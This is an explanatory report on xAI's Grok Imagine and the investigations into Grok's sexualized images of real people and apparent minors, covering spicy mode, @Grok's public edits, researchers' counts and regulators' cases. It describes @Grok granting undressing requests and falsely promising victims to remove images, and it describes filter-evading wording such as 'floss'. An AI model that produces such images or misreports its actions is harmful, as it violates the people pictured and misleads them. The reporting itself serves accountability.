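# The launch of Grok Imagine 1.0 during investigations into Grok's sexualized images

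## What Grok Imagine is and how it came to allow sexual content

Grok Imagine is an image and video generator made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023. Users can create a picture from a written request, edit a photo by describing the change, or turn a still picture into a short video. xAI released version 1.0 on February 2, 2026. By then, authorities in California, Britain, the European Union and elsewhere had opened investigations into xAI, its chatbot Grok or the social network X, because Grok had produced sexualized pictures of real people, some of them apparently children.

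Musk controls all the companies involved, but their names and owners have changed. He bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, which X Corp. runs. xAI released Grok in November 2023. X Corp. and xAI came under the same holding company in March 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which sets out findings under the country's private-sector privacy law. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the parent of that holding company on February 2, 2026, the same day as the Grok Imagine release. SpaceX replaced the xAI brand with "SpaceXAI" in July 2026, according to it-daily's *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*. In October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, a change that Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) links to President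 Trump's push for the term "super intelligence".

### The ways of reaching Grok

People reach Grok by four routes, and a rule or a test that covers one of them often leaves out the rest.

| Route | Who runs it | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account on X | xAI | Into the public thread where the user tagged the account |
| Grok on X, a chat window inside the network | X Corp. | To the user, who can share a link |
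| Standalone Grok (the app and grok.com) | xAI | To the user, who can share a link |
| The API, a paid interface for developers | xAI | To the developer's own software |

For the person pictured, the most important difference between @Grok and the standalone app is that @Grok publishes the result. When someone replies to a woman's photo on X and tags @Grok with a request to change it, the altered picture appears in the same thread, where she and everyone else can see it. The app gives the picture only to the requester, who can then choose whether to share it. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that @Grok didn't need a separate privacy assessment because the account was only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The commissioner disagreed, and has the stronger argument, because a picture posted under the victim's own photo can cause harm immediately.

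xAI has also applied restrictions to one way of accessing Grok's image tools at a time. In January 2026 it began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images, but the standalone app still let people generate them for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

A nonconsensual sexualized image is a picture or video that depicts a real person in a sexual way without that person's consent. It doesn't have to show nudity. A photo of a clothed woman that software has altered to show her in a string bikini qualifies. Companies and lawyers more often use the term "nonconsensual intimate imagery" (NCII), which some laws limit to nudity or sexual acts, so a nonconsensual sexualized image may not count as NCII. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) covers sexual depictions of minors, including AI-generated ones where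 the law extends to them. "Deepfake" is a looser term for synthetic media that shows a person in an event that never happened.

### From image editing to spicy mode

Grok first generated images in August 2024, using another company's model and only inside X. That December, xAI replaced it with its own model, Aurora. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes a network that predicts the next piece of a mixed stream of text and image data. Such a model can edit a photo according to a written instruction, and xAI promised users that ability "soon". The company advertised photorealism and realistic portraits of people as strengths.

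In March 2025, the technology news site The Decoder reported that an "Edit Image" button had begun to appear in X and in Grok's iPhone app, and that xAI was now selling Aurora through the API. The same month, @Grok started making pictures in public threads, and about a month later it could also edit them.

Misuse followed within weeks. In May a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat noticed X users replying to photos of women with the words "remove her clothes". @Grok replied with an image of the woman in lingerie or a bikini, or sometimes with a link to a separate chat containing the image. It refused requests for full nudity, according to Newcombe's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. When an activist asked the account to explain itself, it cited "a gap in our safeguards", but the chatbot generated that reply, so it is not a company statement. After the news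 site 404 Media published the story, @Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported. The fix either did not last or was too narrow. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that rates technology, dates the use of @Grok for sexually explicit deepfakes of real people to the summer of 2025.

Grok Imagine replaced Aurora that same summer, in July according to the Canadian findings, and was better at preserving the face of the person in the original photo. The consumer product, with video, reached paying subscribers on August 4. Users made or chose a picture, then animated it with one of four presets, "Custom", "Normal", "Fun" and "Spicy". PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* reported that an xAI employee had already written, in a since-deleted post, that spicy mode "can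 do nudity". The company was therefore offering sexual output as a feature, though it was not yet clear whom that output would depict.

For *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, asked Grok Imagine for pictures of Taylor Swift "celebrating Coachella with the boys". Weatherbed picked one of the more than 30 results, in which Swift was clothed, and selected "Spicy". On this first attempt, the clip showed Swift stripping to a thong, though Weatherbed had never asked for nudity. Some clips made from other pictures of Swift showed only suggestive movement, but several also showed her undressing.

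The test also showed that xAI had built some checks, at least on written requests and apparent minors. Typed requests for nude pictures produced blank squares, and when Weatherbed chose "Spicy" for generated pictures of children, the software added only ordinary motion. But users could still get nudity by choosing the preset from a menu, and a filter that looks for forbidden words can't catch a request that contains none. xAI's acceptable use policy meanwhile banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner".

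Other outlets got similar but less consistent results. Ticong (2025) reports in *From Taylor to Scarlett* that Deadline's request for Scarlett Johansson on a red carpet produced a clip of the actress lifting her dress, though the tool sometimes blocked it. Ticong also reports Gizmodo's finding that the tool often showed women topless or nude but only removed men's shirts. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC (and Firstpost repeated) that this was "not misogyny by accident, it is by design". Musk claimed that the tool had generated more than 34 million images within about two days, and on August 7 xAI made it free for everyone.

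A week later the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups, including Common Sense Media, asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) describes a test the groups ran on August 11. Grok Imagine did not offer the spicy option for real photos that users uploaded, but it made nude videos from pictures it had generated itself, and users could get those pictures to resemble particular people. The groups gave no count of attempts, but their result agrees with Weatherbed's. They warned that removing the block on uploaded photos, "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment", would bring a flood of deepfakes.

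They also objected to the age check. The mobile app filled in 2000 as the default year of birth, and the website highlighted the button for users over 18. The groups argued that xAI was probably violating consumer protection rules and state laws against AI-generated NCII, which by their count 38 states had passed. The federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, had become law a few months earlier.

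xAI kept the mode. In 2026, when SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, it listed "Spicy" Imagine Mode among its risks and described it, in the wording that PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reproduced, as one of several modes built for "less reserved or irreverent outputs". The possible consequences it named to investors, as quoted by Gizmodo, included "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

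### The Washington Post investigation

On February 2, 2026, the day Grok Imagine 1.0 launched, The Washington Post published an article on why xAI shipped such a mode and kept it. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, people familiar with Musk's thinking, and internal documents. According to the article, Musk returned to xAI full time after leaving his government post in May 2025 and wanted Grok to catch up with ChatGPT, partly through sexual content.

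The reporters had documents for two parts of this. One was a waiver that asked staff on the "human data" team to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Two former employees confirmed receiving it. The team oversees the workers who label Grok's outputs so that engineers can improve them. The other document was source code from grok.com containing the instructions for Grok's "companions", animated characters that chat with users. The instructions for one companion, Ani, told the chatbot to be jealous, possessive and "always a little horny". Another companion's instructions told it to leave the user "wanting more right now".

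Most of the rest comes from people the article does not name. Two of them said that Musk championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Three said that xAI had at first told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing outputs. The aim was to keep the model from getting better at producing such material, since a model learns from what people label. Two people said that rule had changed by the summer of 2025, and one who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine. The same person often saw requests to "undress" someone from the spring on and estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

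Two people said that safety staff at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X found child sexual abuse material largely by matching uploads against a database of known illegal images, which would not include a picture that an AI had just made. X's safety staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell. According to two people, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while rivals such as OpenAI had dozens. That team worked to prevent major harms such as help with cyberweapons. A few senior leaders handled other widespread harms, and three of them announced their departures in early December.

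Musk, xAI and X did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. In January, Musk had said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts explained the exceptions. xAI and X Corp. later told the Canadian commissioner that they had never intended to generate sexualized deepfakes, and that before the scandal began they already had filters on requests and outputs and checks against lists of known CSAM.

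The documents prove less than the article suggests. They show that xAI expected its staff to handle sexual material and wrote sexual characters to hold users' attention. Neither finding concerns photos of real people, and the article relies on unnamed sources to link the flirtatious chatbots to images that undressed strangers. Those sources are not alone in describing problems at xAI. Twelve current and former workers told Business Insider in 2025 that they regularly encountered sexually explicit material in their work, including AI-generated CSAM, according to Futurism. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported on a June 2026 lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer. He alleges that xAI fired him the previous September, shortly before he was to present safety concerns about Grok to its leaders.

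The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora but did not add Grok Imagine to that assessment until March 2026. In its assessment of Grok, xAI named sexual exploitation as a possible misuse but rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk given its safeguards.

### Image editing for everyone on X

On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X that let any user edit anyone's picture. Musk promoted it on Christmas Day with a video in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple. X did not notify the person who had posted the photo and offered no way to opt out, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Artists announced they would stop posting their work.

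The ability to edit other users' images was not entirely new, though much of the coverage treated it as new. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) pointed out that X's mobile app had allowed it since at least April, through a menu that appeared when users pressed and held a picture. Few people had noticed this feature. On the web, the button now appeared whenever the cursor passed over an image. Clicking it took the user to grok.com, where Standalone Grok made the change, and the user could then download the result or post it on X.

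The block that the consumer groups had found in August applied to "spicy" videos made from uploaded photos. The December button edited still images, and it worked on any photo posted on the network. Users soon found that they could also tag @Grok and get the altered picture in public, using innocuous words such as "floss" to request a string-thin bikini. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that many people complained. One nonprofit estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in the eleven days from December 29.

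## The sexualized images of December 2025 and January 2026

Most of the documented abuse took place in public replies to people's own photos, where users tagged @Grok with instructions such as "put her in a bikini".

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports that Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking @Grok to strip her to a bikini. She thought little of it because she assumed the chatbot would refuse. Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X, and when she protested there, other users asked for more explicit ones.

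Software that undresses people in photos is years older than Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a 2026 paper by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology, explains what changed when such a tool became part of a social network. It divides the older process into four steps. An abuser had to find a capable tool, usually a dedicated "nudifier" site or app, obtain and upload a photo of the target, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere. Each step took some effort or skill, and a person who had made a fake still had to decide to publish it. With @Grok, the tool is already on the network, the target's photo usually is too, and generating the picture also publishes it, so one reply covers all four steps.

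Strangers could also build on each other's edits in the thread. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes the case of Maddie, a 23-year-old pre-med student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. On New Year's Day she found that one user had told @Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and that another had then told it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and never heard back. When she reported a different post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

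Other victims argued with @Grok in the thread. It often apologized and promised to remove the picture, but many of the pictures stayed up. A costume performer who goes by Mikomi told the same reporters that blocking the account did not work either. In an earlier audit by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), which Fontana and colleagues summarize, reports of nonconsensual sexual content on X led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got content removed quickly.

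Requests to undress people had been increasing through December, and the number of images jumped on New Year's Eve. That day Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) compared the nine days before those posts with the nine days that began with them. @Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the first period and more than 4.4 million in the second, about fourteen times as many.

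Musk's posts may not explain the whole increase. The new edit button was about a week old, and *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that, late that month, Grok "apparently began granting" a large number of requests to modify other people's pictures. A count of finished images can't show how much of the increase came from more requests and how much from Grok granting more of them. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced, without mentioning the images, that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

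### The counts on X

Reuters reviewed public requests to @Grok over ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, on Friday, January 2, and counted 102 attempts to put a person in a photograph into a bikini. Most of the targets were young women. A few were men, celebrities or politicians, and one was a monkey. @Grok complied fully at least 21 times and partly in seven more cases, sometimes by stripping a woman to her underwear but going no further. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, and Reuters could not establish what @Grok had done in at least one case, so @Grok may also have complied with some of the other 74.

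Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI-generated material, gave a lower figure. On December 31 it saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the image stream it was monitoring, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative, and it covers only the images the company observed.

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analyzed the images that @Grok posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", or about 160,000 in total. Indicator mistakenly reported 6,700 as the total for the 24 hours.

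Oh also compared X with the five other leading websites for such content, which according to The Star "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the combined figure for all five. That would put @Grok's output at about 85 times theirs, but if each site averaged 79, the five produced 395 an hour and the ratio drops to 17. On either reading, @Grok produced far more than the five sites combined.

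*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covered December 25 to January 1. Bouchaud, who works for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images that @Grok had made for about 8,500 users, without selecting for any kind of content. A Google Gemini model then classified the people in each image by apparent age and gender and by whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. About 53 percent of the images showed a person in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those showed people who appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got matching proportions.

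In 2 percent of the images, or about 400, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), notes that these people were "not necessarily in minimal attire", so the figure is not the share of sexualized images of children. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the generated images showed children under five. The 30 images make up 0.15 percent of the sample, and a few of the people in them may have been adults because the cutoff was "18 or younger".

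The two largest estimates appeared on January 22. Conger and colleagues took the total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts from X. They then used one AI model to identify images containing women and another to classify images as sexual or not, running both on 525,000 images that @Grok had posted between January 1 and 7. The reporters also reviewed a selection by hand. At least 41 percent of the images were classified as both containing women and sexual. Applying that share to the full total gives 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

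The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that @Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, and 101 of those as likely to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced a table that scales these counts up to estimates of 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 likely to show children. Many outlets have repeated the first estimate as three million.

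Red Hot Cyber reported that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether an image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualized and how old the person looked. A spokesperson later told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). CCDH counted cartoon-style images of children separately, estimating about 9,900.

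The estimate of three million is more reliable than the estimate for children. If the sample was random, chance could move the three million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children rests on 101 pictures, each standing for about 231 others, and chance gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It is also more sensitive to software errors. If the model wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand as a sexualized child, those errors would make up about a fifth of the 101. Human review reduces that risk, but people also disagree about whether a stranger is 17 or 19.

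On January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

### Why the estimates differ

Dividing each total by the length of its period makes the counts easier to compare. All of them concern the @Grok account and cover only still images.

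| Who counted | Period | What qualified | Share of @Grok's images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 10 minutes, January 2 | Requests to put someone in a photo into a bikini | Not measured | About 610 requests |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | About 6,700 |
| Bouchaud | December 25–January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |
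| Conger and colleagues | December 31–January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | December 29–January 8 | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65% | About 11,400 |

Much of the gap between the Times's and CCDH's estimates arises because only CCDH counted images of men. Bouchaud's data can be used for a rough check. If 53 percent of images showed people in minimal attire and women appeared in 81 percent of those, then about 43 percent of all images showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times's 41 percent. The same adjustment would lower CCDH's 65 percent to about 53, closing half of the gap. CCDH's broader definition probably accounts for some of the rest. It covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, along with sexual poses and pictures that showed sexual fluids. The Times used a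 model to classify images as sexual, and its reporters described their estimate as conservative.

Oh's numbers are harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour made up 85 percent of the output, @Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, but the Times's total works out to about 20,000 an hour. January 5 and 6 may have been slow days, Oh's collection may have missed many posts, or the 85 percent may apply to a different period. In the first two cases, Oh's hourly figure would understate how much @Grok was producing at its busiest.

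The much smaller number from Reuters comes from a ten-minute period two days into the nine-day surge, when its reporters looked for one kind of request. They did not try to estimate a total, so the number does not show that the surge was minor.

None of the large counts establishes how many images showed a real person who had not consented. CCDH did not examine the users' requests, as Engadget pointed out, so its count of three million includes images of people the software invented from written descriptions. It could also include photos that adults edited of themselves, and joke pictures like the one Musk posted of himself. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) overstates the number of deepfakes in its title, because a picture of an invented person is not a deepfake of anyone.

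Good indirect evidence suggests that real people made up much of the total. Bouchaud found that terms such as "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were prominent in the requests for images, and that only 6 percent of the images showed recognizable public figures. Bouchaud concluded that most of the others were probably ordinary users or minor influencers, though this again does not account for invented people. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. More than 95 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies were to another person's post. But many people tag @Grok to ask a question, and Bouchaud classed "at least a quarter" of the mentions as requests for images. The follow-up by AI Forensics describes all 50,000 as requests for images, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

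The same follow-up states that 83 percent of requesters appeared to be male. That figure is based on the approximately 30 percent of requesters whose profile picture showed a face, and a check of recognizable first names gave nearly the same result. It supports the conclusion that most requesters were men, provided that those who hid their faces and names were not very different.

Examining the pictures more carefully would not show whether the people in them had consented. When Fontana and colleagues had three people label a later set of @Grok conversations, the labelers sometimes disagreed on whether a picture showed a real person, or whether the original and edited versions showed the same person. To judge consent, the researchers looked at whether a user had written about "me" or about someone else. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy, since a user can falsely claim to be the woman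 in the photo, and someone who writes "her" may have her permission.

The counts also leave out some abuse. One user replied to a photo of Mikomi, a cancer survivor, by telling @Grok to "make her bald like if she had cancer". A count based on revealing clothes would miss the result if she was fully dressed in it. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which can violate her without showing anything that a classifier would label as sexual.

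The results also depend on when the images were sampled. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10 percent by January 13 and 14. By then, X had restricted image generation on the account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics's explanation for the drop is that X had also added some safeguards. This is more plausible than the paywall alone, because there is little reason to think that subscribers were so much less interested in such images.

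### Video and the standalone app

The public counts of @Grok's posts leave out what people made in the standalone app and on grok.com. Outsiders could not count that material in the same way because the software gave it only to the user. Some of it became public by accident. Pressing the "share" button created a link, and Google had indexed many of these links, so anyone could find the material by searching. According to heise online, Wired found a collection of it in early January that included photorealistic sexual videos, some with blood added and some apparently of famous women.

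AI Forensics examined about 800 of the recovered items. Wired reported that almost a tenth of them appeared to show photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. This is the only figure from these weeks that includes video, and the material is much more explicit than the bikini edits on X. The figure can't be used to estimate a total, because the sample contained only items whose makers had created a share link and that someone had later found. There is no way to know how they compare with the items users kept private.

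AI Forensics later analyzed two thousand user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The researchers sent the items that seemed to depict minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that identifies and reports CSAM.

*AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), published on January 8 by Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, reported that users of a dark web forum had boasted of making sexualized and topless images of girls with Grok Imagine. The foundation's analysts confirmed finding images of children aged 11 to 13 that were illegal under British law and appeared to come from the tool. They published no count, and their attribution rests partly on what the forum's users claimed. Six days after the report, Musk said he knew of no naked underage images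 that Grok had made.

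## The investigations open when the product launched

When xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0 on February 2, 2026, authorities in France, Britain, California, Canada and the European Union had formal investigations open into X, xAI or both over Grok's sexualized images. None had reached a final decision. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, confirmed in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated February 4, that it had sent neither company a notice of contravention, which sets out a breach. California's attorney general had declared in a press release and a demand letter that xAI's practices violated state law, but no court had ruled on it.

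| Authority | Opened | Law | Main question | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutor | January 2, as an addition to an inquiry from 2025 | French criminal law | Did X or its managers commit crimes through the spread of sexual deepfakes and other material? | For the deepfake offense, up to two years in prison and €60,000 |
| Ofcom (Britain) | January 12 | Online Safety Act 2023 | Did X assess the risk of illegal content, keep it from users and remove it quickly? | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
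| California attorney general | January 14 | State laws on sexual deepfakes, CSAM and unfair business practices | Did xAI break the law by building and keeping features that help people make such images? | Civil and criminal provisions apply; the office named no amount |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | January 15 | Federal private-sector privacy law (PIPEDA) | Did X Corp. and xAI have valid consent to use people's personal information for deepfakes? | No fine; the commissioner makes recommendations |
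| European Commission | January 26 | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes announced a similar investigation under state law in her office's undated *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*.

### Britain's two regulators

Ofcom contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users, and opened its investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom judges whether the company took appropriate steps to keep people in Britain from seeing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, and whether it removed such material swiftly once it knew about it. Ofcom does not tell X which posts to delete, because the Act regulates how a platform is run. The case page, *Investigation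 into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), also lists duties to assess the risks to children and to use effective age checks to keep them from seeing pornography.

One of these duties requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service, and Ofcom was examining whether X had done so. December's Edit Image button is an obvious candidate for such a change. The duty would also apply to any important Grok feature that X added while the case was open.

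Ofcom can impose a large maximum fine, but the procedure is slow. If it finds a breach, it must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. On January 9, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had raised the possibility of banning X. Ofcom was more cautious and warned that the law sets a high bar for blocking a site because of the effect on freedom of expression.

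The day after the launch, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X and not xAI. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search the internet and cannot produce pornography falls outside the Act. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, pictures and videos that the chatbot makes without searching the internet generally come under the Act only if they are pornographic or if people can share them with other users of the chatbot. If they are pornographic, the provider must check users' ages.

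Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". If someone used the Grok app to make a sexual video of a coworker and kept it, Ofcom could not investigate how the app had produced it, though X's duties to limit and remove the video would apply if they posted it there. Ofcom was still considering a narrower case against xAI over age checks.

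British criminal law had a similar gap on the day of the launch. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime, even if software had made the image. But creating one without consent, or asking someone else to create it, did not become a crime until February 6, a few days after the launch. Possessing sexual images of children was already illegal, whether the images were real or artificial.

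The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigations on February 3, and these do cover the standalone app. According to the ICO (2026), it is investigating both xAI and the company that provides X over Grok's "potential to produce harmful sexualised image and video content". A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, so companies must process it lawfully, fairly and transparently. The ICO wanted to know whether the companies had met that standard and built suitable safeguards into Grok's design. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

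Data protection law fits the problem better than the Online Safety Act in one respect, because the possible violation occurs when the software processes someone's photo, whether the result appears in a public thread or on one user's phone. The ICO had asked both companies for information by January 7 and had not yet decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach.

### California and Canada

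Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported on January 14 that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had announced an investigation that day. He wanted to establish whether xAI had broken the law in developing and maintaining features that make it easier to create nonconsensual sexual material. CyberScoop noted that he did not at first specify which laws he had in mind. According to CalMatters (2026), Sam Dordulian, a lawyer who used to work in the sex crimes unit of the Los Angeles district attorney's office, thought X and xAI appeared to be violating AB 621, the state's ban on pornographic deepfakes.

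Two days later, Bonta sent xAI a cease and desist letter. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a section of the Civil Code on digitally made sexual depictions, sections of the Penal Code on CSAM and intimate images, and the state's general law against unfair business practices. Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem.

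The letter demanded that xAI stop creating such material and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" its creation. Musk had blamed users and promised "consequences" for anyone who made illegal content with Grok, but under Bonta's wording, xAI could be liable even if a court decided that the user had made the picture.

For adults, the letter's demands cover only "digitized sexually explicit material". Many of the pictures that researchers counted in January showed women in bikinis or underwear, and it is uncertain how many of those a court would call sexually explicit. For minors, the demands cover images of a child "engaging in or simulating sexual conduct", which may leave out some of the pictures of girls in swimwear.

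Canada's inquiry avoids most of this difficulty because it is based on consent. Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had been investigating X Corp. since February 27, 2025, after a complaint about its use of Canadians' personal information to train AI models. On January 14, 2026, he decided to extend that case to explicit deepfakes and to open a related one into xAI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X*, 2026). He informed the companies the same day and the public on January 15.

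In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that both companies had broken the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Under the act, a company generally needs a person's knowledge and consent to collect, use or disclose information about them, and may do so only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. An altered photo of an identifiable woman counts as information about her even though what it shows is false, so the commissioner did not need to settle how much clothing the software had removed. He could only recommend changes, and the companies could refuse them.

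### The European Commission

The DSA gives extra duties to very large platforms such as X. They must identify the "systemic risks" their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and take measures to reduce them. On January 26 the European Commission opened a case on whether X had done this for Grok. The case also covers whether X had sent regulators a separate risk assessment before it deployed Grok features with a critical impact on the platform's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Like Ofcom's question about significant changes, this partly concerns how X releases products.

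In the same announcement, the Commission also extended a case from December 2023 to cover the systems that choose which posts users see, including X's planned switch to one based on Grok. News reports sometimes combined this measure with the first, but it does not concern sexualized images. The €120 million fine that the Commission had imposed on X the previous month is also unrelated to the images. IT-Online, which reprinted the full press release, attributes the fine to deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricted data access for researchers.

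Once the Commission opened a formal case, national regulators could no longer enforce the DSA against X on the same points. Ireland's media regulator, which normally supervises X because the company has its EU base there, joined the investigation in a supporting role. The Commission could also impose interim measures before it reached a decision. Particle's *EU Opens DSA Probe Into X Over Grok Deepfakes* reports that officials mentioned changes to X's algorithms or a suspension of the chatbot, and gives the maximum fine as 6 percent of turnover.

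The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is strong language for the start of a case. X had already announced restrictions on Grok, but one official told reporters that the restrictions had not convinced the Commission, according to a press report quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

### The Paris inquiry and the search of X's offices

The French case was the oldest on this list and covered the widest range of suspected offenses. It was also the only one that a prosecutor had run under criminal law from the start. It initially concerned a different subject. On January 12, 2025, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports, from a member of parliament and a senior official at a public institution, alleging that X's algorithm had been used for foreign interference. The office passed the case to the national gendarmerie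 that July (Paris prosecutor's office, 2025).

Prosecutors then found that X had changed its tool for detecting CSAM in 2025 and that its reports of such material in France to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had fallen by 81.4 percent between June and October. In November they added suspected complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM to the investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk’s X Offices in France*. On January 2, 2026, lawmakers Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel alerted prosecutors to the deepfakes. The office added their complaints to the existing file, as Paganini (2026) reported in *French authorities investigate AI ‘undressing’ deepfakes on X*. The penalties for the deepfake offense in the table come from VOI's *AI Grok Scandal Explodes in France, Deepfake Naked Women to Teenagers*.

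On February 3 investigators searched X's French offices. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced that the gendarmerie's cybercrime unit was carrying out the search, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. It listed seven suspected offenses:

- complicity in possessing CSAM
- complicity in distributing CSAM, as part of an organized group
- sexual deepfakes
- denial of crimes against humanity, which relates to Holocaust denial that Grok had produced
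- fraudulent extraction of data
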